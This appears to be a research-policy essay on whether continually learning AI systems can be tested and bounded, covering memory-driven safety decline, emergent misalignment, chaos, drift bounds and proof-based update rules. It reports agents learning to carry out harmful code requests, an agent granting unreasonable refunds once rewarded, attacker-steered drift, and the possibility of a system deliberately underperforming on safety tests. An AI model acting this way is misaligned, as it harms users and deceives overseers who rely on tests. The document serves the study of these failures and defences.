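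Depending on the model, in 18% to 39% of the household cases where memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one, the memory had mainly taught the agent the correct format for its commands. Without the memory, the agent had been harmless because it was failing at the task. Thorough elicitation before release should uncover that kind of danger, which makes this part of the change less worrying.

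Shao and colleagues found a larger drop in refusals in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies. It had refused nearly all of a set of requests for harmful code before this, but refused barely half of them with the strategies in its prompt. The researchers did not report a test with an equally long prompt without the strategies, so some of the drop may have had other causes, such as the prompt's length.

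Safe behaviour also declined when a system improved how it organised its work. A program called AFlow tried different arrangements of steps for a coding task and settled on one that generated three answers and combined them into a final one. The final step of this seemingly harmless arrangement favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request is often the most dangerous.

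The researchers then told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the final step to consider safety.

| Response to requests for harmful code | Before learning | After learning | After learning, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding agent with memory: carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
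| AFlow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow: carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The instructions restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. Deleting the coding agent's strategies would restore all of its lost refusals, since its weights never changed, but would also erase whatever it had learned about software.

Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a customer service simulation, Shao and colleagues tested an agent after every ten conversations. It behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by the 60th conversation its safety had collapsed. The simulation was small, with ten test questions, but it suggests that a regulator who tests monthly could miss such a change for most of a month.

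Other results from the same study are weaker evidence about ordinary use. Seven leading models behaved unsafely in about 72% of cases when given memories in which a bad shortcut had earned good ratings, and never without them, but the researchers wrote those memories. Agents that made a software tool for one task and reused it for a riskier one acted unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. There was no comparison group without reuse, so the agents might have done just as badly with a tool made for the second task.

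### Preserving and restoring safe behaviour

Several experiments suggest that developers could prevent much of this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces broad misbehaviour to a small part of the model's internal activity that exists before fine-tuning and resembles a character the model can adopt. When the researchers blocked that activity throughout training, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Editing the weights after training did not remove the tendency. A developer would therefore have to block this activity during every update, and know in advance which activity to block.

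Correcting a model after harmful training has had more mixed results, and the same correction can fully restore one behaviour but only partly restore another. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity towards honesty as it wrote. Misaligned answers fell to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. On a separate test of honesty, the corrected model scored 79.4% or 74.6%, depending on the method, compared with 56.3% for the original model before the harmful training.

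Extra safety training after the learning had a smaller effect. When Shao and colleagues tried it on one of the models that had trained on its own problems, the share of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the model's original level. Changing the pace of training may not help much either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found none that clearly improved behaviour at a similar level of success on the narrow task.

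The method of training could matter more. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using answers it already produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning teaches it to copy answers that may be very different from its own, so reinforcement learning might disturb old behaviour less. This isn't guaranteed, since the goblins spread through reinforcement learning, and Domingues and colleagues cite two studies in which it caused emergent misalignment.

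A simple remedy for agents that learn through memory is to store examples of refusals in that memory. Zhao and colleagues found that these examples largely prevented the rise in harmful behaviour, even when the memory also contained harmful tasks the agent had completed. But the agent succeeded at fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often. Customers would quickly notice this and might push the developer to remove the examples.

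A remedy can also hide the problem. According to Domingues and colleagues, some remedies produce models that pass the standard tests but still misbehave in particular contexts. Inspectors of a repaired system should therefore include tasks that closely resemble what it learned from.

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Pacchiardi and colleagues treat emergent misalignment and the goblins only as analogues of what continual learning might do, because both came from training that people planned and ran. They expect gradual learning to create more opportunities for failure, since changes accumulate.

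Emergent misalignment experiments probably exaggerate the danger from ordinary customers in one respect. Almost all the training examples in these experiments are bad, whereas most of what people teach an assistant is harmless. Domingues and colleagues also trained models on good answers to the same questions, and those models hardly changed. But a little bad material spread across many subjects might do more harm than its quantity suggests. The study of persona subspaces found that dividing a fixed amount of bad data among more subjects increased broad misalignment. A central model that learns from everyone would receive some bad examples in nearly every subject.

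Users also seldom reward a refusal, which gives ordinary use a bias that these data sets lack. In the memory experiments, which come closer to ordinary use, agents learned from completing tasks and still became less safe. But a benchmark of web or household tasks covers much less than a year of someone's work. Users who deliberately steer a system's learning could change its behaviour faster than experiments on harmless tasks suggest.

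The evidence is therefore stronger for memory than for weight updates. It supports clearing memory between sessions, or at least testing a system with its memories loaded, more than it supports any forecast of how a model would behave after a year of them.

### An experiment with a frozen control

A developer could settle much of the question for memory by recruiting volunteers from its existing customers. It would switch memory on for a random half and give the other half a frozen model with an empty memory store. Both groups would use the assistant normally for a year. Every month, testers would examine copies of the instances with learning switched off. General-purpose products don't yet offer weight updates, so researchers would have to simulate the year for those in the kind of sandbox Pacchiardi and colleagues propose.

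The tests should cover refusals, honesty, obedience to stated limits and excessive caution, and report a separate result for each. Some questions should look like the user's normal work. Following Zhao and colleagues, a third group could receive irrelevant text of the same length as the memories, to show whether any change in behaviour came from the content of the memories rather than their length.

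Small changes in refusal rates take many tests to detect. If the frozen assistants refused 99% of dangerous requests and the learning ones 98%, testers would need about 2,300 requests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if answers from the same assistant tended to be alike. If only one in 1,000 learning assistants went wrong as abruptly as the refund agent, a study would have to follow about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one such collapse.

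If the two groups stayed close on every measure for the whole year, regulators could reasonably issue certificates that assume good behaviour for that long, provided the product and its learning method stayed the same. If behaviour declined slowly and steadily, they could use the rate of decline to decide when to retest. Sudden collapses in a few assistants would be hardest to deal with, because the group's average could still look excellent. Regulators would then have to rely on protections that learning can't alter, such as wiping the memory or placing fixed controls outside the system.

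## Whether future behaviour can be predicted or bounded

A regulator who approves limits in advance or retests at intervals assumes that a system won't change unpredictably between checks. The case of the agent whose safety collapsed after one well-rated refund suggests that this assumption can fail. Pacchiardi and colleagues give two general reasons why it might, both from the study of dynamical systems, in which each state depends on the one before.

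### Chaos and stable states

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. Meteorologists understand the equations that govern the weather, but they can't forecast it months ahead because they can't measure today's atmosphere precisely enough.

Learning systems might behave the same way. Suppose two copies of CodeBot differ by one word in one note. That word affects which note each copy retrieves for its next task, which affects the program it writes and saves. After a few months, the copies could have different skills. If they did, a monitor that couldn't detect the original difference would give both copies the same forecast and be wrong about at least one. Adding randomness doesn't remove the problem, because random systems can amplify small differences too.

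The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable states, which mathematicians call attractors. Each attractor has a basin, the set of starting points that lead to it. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a Hopfield network, an early neural network that stores several patterns and restores a damaged version of any one of them. A tester who tried only damaged versions of one pattern would never discover the others.

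Stored memory could have a similar effect. An assistant that has saved careful methods will retrieve them, succeed with them and save more like them. Another copy that happened to save a few reckless shortcuts could reinforce those instead. If every simulated user in a sandbox starts the system off carefully, testers will never see it reinforce reckless shortcuts.

A system can have one or both of these obstacles. An attacker can exploit either, and the resulting behaviour may last long after the attack ends.

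### Why absence is harder to prove

Researchers can demonstrate chaos with one pair of almost identical copies of a system that move apart exponentially, and another stable state with one history that ends in it. To prove that a system has neither, they would need a result that holds for every state it could reach. Trials can't cover all of those states, since even ten lessons with fixed content can arrive in 3,628,800 different orders.

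Sampling supports a weaker claim. If 1,000 simulated copies all end up safe, testers can be fairly confident that no more than about 0.3% of copies would go wrong. As with random tests of released instances, that still allows for up to about 3,000 unsafe copies in a million. The estimate holds only if real customers behave like the simulated ones.

Testing nearby starting points may not help much either. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that the boundaries between basins can be fractal, so even starting points very close together can lead to different states.

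A prohibition doesn't require an exact forecast, however. We can rule out a temperature of 80°C in London on a given day next year without knowing what the temperature will be. Similarly, a regulator could accept a system that changes unpredictably if its abilities are certain to stay below the forbidden level.

### A bound on drift

Let d be the system's distance from the tested snapshot, and suppose that each update leaves the system at a distance of at most qd + e, where e is the most new drift one update can add. Drift from earlier updates shrinks with each new update if q is below 1 and can grow if q is above 1.

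If a system starts at d = 0, its drift after n updates is at most e(1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹). When q is below 1, this sum never exceeds e ÷ (1 − q). With q = 0.9 and e = 0.01, drift never exceeds 0.1, however long the system learns. In the table, e stays at 0.01 and only q changes.

| q | Largest drift after 10 updates | After 100 updates | After 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
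| 0.99 | 0.096 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.01 | 0.105 | 1.7 | about 21,000 |

The last three rows are almost the same after ten updates, so a short trial could easily fail to distinguish a system whose drift levels off from one whose drift has no useful limit.

These are worst cases. With q = 1, drift reaches 10 only if all 1,000 updates push the system in the same direction. Updates in random directions would mostly cancel out, typically leaving the system about 0.3 from its starting point. But a customer with one speciality, or an attacker, would push it consistently in one direction.

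Chaos limits how far ahead a system can be forecast. If two copies of a system start 0.0001 apart and the gap grows by 1% a step, after 1,000 steps it is 0.0001 × 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.1. A regulator who could tolerate an error of 0.1 could forecast 694 steps ahead, and measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would add only 231 steps. The natural logarithm of the growth factor, here about 0.01 per step, is the system's Lyapunov exponent, and a positive exponent is the usual sign of chaos.

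The drift includes useful learning, so a low q also makes the system forget lessons sooner. At q = 0.9, each update removes a tenth of the existing drift, so an old lesson loses half its effect in about seven updates. Users want lessons to last, which is a reason to set q closer to 1.

### What the distance would have to measure

This bound is informative about danger only if d is connected to ability. Legal limits on drift also depend on how distance is measured. In the invented case with 100 fields, the tested system far exceeds the experts in 60, and the legal limit is 95. Suppose researchers could show that ability never rises by more than K fields for each unit of distance. A drift limit of 0.1 would then keep the system below 95 fields as long as K was less than 350.

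They would have to show this for every state the system could reach, and small changes can have large effects. Fan and colleagues' model raised a damaged copy's score from zero to 33% by repairing part of one layer. A single note containing a password or a working method could also suddenly make a long task possible.

Researchers have proposed other measures for memory. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) compares embeddings (numerical summaries of text) of the current memory and a trusted record, and describes the result as a proxy. Notes on carrying out an attack and on preventing it may use similar words, so their embeddings could be close. *DriftGuard* (2026) instead estimates how a memory changes an agent's next action and the later effects on security and the task. This estimate is closer to what a regulator needs, but it covers only the situations tested.

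The most direct choice would be to let d stand for the rise in dangerous ability itself. The inequality would then give a regulator the right guarantee, but someone would have to prove that no lesson from any user could add more than e. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) discusses a related condition, under which a system would settle near a particular state, but only as an intuition, because the researchers had no access to a deployed model's true states or the rule by which they change.

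### Experiments on systems with memory

The most relevant experiment from 2026 tested agents that write notes after each task and use them later. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two such memory methods on three collections of web-browsing tasks. They repeated each experiment three times and compared the results with the same agent's results without memory.

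In 17 of 24 comparisons, memory made the success rate vary more from run to run. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 percentage points without memory and 7.8 with one memory method. Chance events early in a run affected what the agent wrote down, and those notes affected its later work.

The order of the tasks also mattered. With the usual order, which tends to run from easy to hard, one method improved the average score by 1.5 points, a gain small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, it scored 4.5 points below the agent without memory. Some notes contained advice the agent couldn't follow, such as sending commands directly to a website's software when it had only a browser. Better instructions and feedback recovered 31% of the loss.

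Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, and Ye and colleagues measured overall success, not dangerous abilities. Their results still show that testing in a sandbox with an orderly sequence of tasks could mislead a regulator. The results don't establish whether chaos, several stable states or ordinary random variation caused the differences.

*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) describes another experiment, in which committees of five AI agents debated 12 policy questions for 20 rounds. The researchers removed randomness, so identical runs gave identical results. When they changed a question's wording or formatting but not its meaning, the committees' preferences usually moved apart over the rounds, and their final recommendations often changed.

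Shimao and colleagues also repeated identical prompts on commercial models, where some randomness remained. On one health question, the average gap between runs grew by about 2% a round when the committee was five copies of one model, and by about 10% when it was five different models. Letting the agents see only three past arguments instead of 15 slowed this growth in all four scenarios tested. They don't claim to have proved chaos in the strict mathematical sense.

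*Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), a follow-up, traced how such a difference can begin. A model picks each token by scoring the alternatives, and sometimes the top two scores are nearly equal. At these points, the researchers altered a model's internal activity by amounts ranging from a tiny fraction of its size to its full size. The text changed within ten tokens in 11.8% of trials, compared with none of 2,560 trials where one token was clearly ahead. More than half of the changes came from the largest alteration, and without it the rate was about 6%. The researchers followed 15 of the changed texts through the rest of the debate, and three led to a different final decision. Because they had selected these cases, the result shows that one token can change the decision but not how often it does.

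There is also evidence that models' behaviour can settle into stable states. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate copies of themselves for 20 turns on 20 topics. Each model's conversations tended to end in a characteristic style and content, even when the researchers repeated some of them with different random choices. But when two different models talked, some shifted their partners towards their own style and content much more strongly than others did. Testing one model by itself could therefore fail to show how it would behave with other models.

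*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) examined how easily someone could push a system out of such a state. Kaplanski repeatedly fed a small model its own text and inserted other text partway through. When the loop kept only its last 12,000 characters, a 400-token insertion had a lasting effect in about 36% of runs. When the loop kept everything, the same insertion had a lasting effect in about 50% of runs, and a 1,500-token insertion did in 75–80%. Even without an insertion, about 35% of paired runs ended in different states, so researchers need to subtract this ordinary variation before attributing a change to an attack.

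Kaplanski worked alone and mostly with one model. In these debates and loops, the only memory was the session text. None of the experiments tracked how a general assistant's abilities changed over months of notes or weight updates.

### What Rice's theorem leaves possible

Since trials can't cover every state, a regulator might want a mathematical proof. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns behavioural properties, which depend only on what a program does and not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't rule out a proof for a particular program.

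Suppose an inspector had a test that could always determine whether a program would ever print a forbidden message. For any program P, the inspector could write a second program that runs P silently and prints the message if P finishes. Testing the second program would show whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it finishes, so the test can't exist.

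The law could require developers to submit a proof that each system will not become superintelligent, and regulators could refuse any system without one. They would then not need a test that works on every program, which Rice's theorem rules out. The theorem doesn't prevent engineers from writing programs in a restricted form that makes such proofs possible. This would be hard in practice because today's large networks were not built to be checked, and nobody has a formal definition of superintelligence for a proof to use.

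*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a proof about learning. Its method sets a lower and an upper limit for each weight. It then proves that any combination of weights within these limits keeps the model's accuracy on an earlier task above a required level. Whatever the model learns next, the software moves any weight that crosses a limit back to that limit.

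The proof covers every state in a region, as a proof of safety must. The researchers tested the method on image recognition and on tasks such as classifying hate speech. In one image experiment, they updated only the network's last layer after the first task. The calculated limits become less useful as networks get deeper and wider, and the early layers may end up almost frozen. The proof also covers only the specified measure, and it wouldn't stop a system from learning through notes.

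### Changing only after a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s, uses proofs to decide when to change its own code. It contains a formal description of its code and surroundings, and a utility function that assigns a value to possible outcomes. The machine may rewrite any of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that making the change now is worth more than continuing to search for a better one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that every such change is globally optimal in that sense.

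The guarantee depends on the machine's assumptions about the world. If those are wrong, a valid proof can justify a harmful change. For a general assistant, the assumptions would have to cover people, the internet and future events. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that such proofs are difficult to obtain for learning systems, because researchers have only noisy measurements of the systems' performance.

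A Gödel machine might also violate a prohibition if it proved that becoming superintelligent was the best way to achieve its goals. Its designers would have to forbid superintelligence in its utility function, which again requires a formal definition of the term.

### Accepting updates on statistical evidence

High-confidence policy improvement relies on data instead of proof. In a version that Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2015, a program uses records of the current system's decisions to choose a possible replacement. It then uses separate records to estimate how well the replacement would have done, and calculates a lower limit that allows for chance. The program accepts the replacement only if that limit meets a required standard. With a 5% error rate, a replacement that falls below the standard has at most a 5% chance of passing.

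This method assumes that future cases will resemble the recorded ones, but a learning assistant may change what users ask. The method also gives more weight to records of decisions that the replacement would have been more likely to make, and these weights can become very large on long tasks. If the replacement were 10% more likely to make each of 100 recorded choices, that record would get a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, so a few such records could determine the whole result.

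Repeated updates make errors more likely. If a system proposed 100 harmful updates and each had a 5% chance of passing, about five would get through. Wu and colleagues therefore divide one error allowance among all the updates.

That can make the rule too strict to be useful. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested two versions of this approach on agents that rewrote their own instructions, memory and workflow. One version accepted no updates, and the other accepted three across all the runs.

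Gao and colleagues' method, TRUST, instead limits the expected share of harmful updates among those accepted. A simple rule that accepted any update with a higher test score made a mistake about 46% of the time, compared with about 3% for TRUST. But TRUST's guarantee was weaker than this result, allowing up to 30% of accepted updates to reduce performance by ten percentage points or more. The guarantee also depends on an assumption about how much reusing test questions distorts the scores, and the researchers can't determine the exact correction from the data.

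A system that tries enough changes will find one that scores well on a test by luck. If 1,000 useless variants answer ten yes-or-no questions at random, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets them all right. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) concludes that a better test score is not enough evidence of real improvement unless the range of possible changes stays limited relative to the amount of data.

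The larger problem for a prohibition is that these methods are meant to keep performance from falling, so they would allow a reliable improvement even if it took the system closer to superintelligence. A regulator could instead accept an update only if the data ruled out a significant rise in dangerous abilities. The statistics would be similar, but the system might deliberately underperform on the tests, and the tests would not cover abilities that nobody had listed.

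### Designing learning to be predictable

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend testing current systems for chaos and multiple stable states, then using the results to design better ones.

Contractive update rules make two copies of a system more alike when they receive the same experiences, so small initial differences fade. In the drift example, this is the case where q is below 1. Such a rule makes long forecasts easier, but the system may lose old lessons its users want it to keep.

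Developers can also choose what the system seeks when it has no task. A curious system explores more, which lets testers see states they would otherwise miss but also makes its behaviour more sensitive to small differences. A system that tries to avoid surprises is steadier, but it may settle into a state that is hard to leave.

The other two approaches, gated adaptation and circuit-breakers, could be part of an approved change plan, as described earlier. With q = 1 and e = 0.01, resetting the system to the tested snapshot after every ten updates would keep drift at or below 0.1. The experiments with shorter memories offer some support for such resets. A circuit-breaker would work only if monitors detected the problem in time.

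Sceptics may argue that no general-purpose learner can avoid both chaos and multiple stable states. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this may be true but reply that researchers can't tell without building and testing such systems.

The sceptical view is more convincing about stable states than about chaos. A useful general learner should specialise differently depending on its experience, so it will probably have many possible end states. That is compatible with a prohibition if all of them are far below the forbidden level. If nobody can show that they are, frequent resets would still limit how long each copy can learn, but a regulator would have to choose the interval between resets without knowing how much capability a system could gain in that time.
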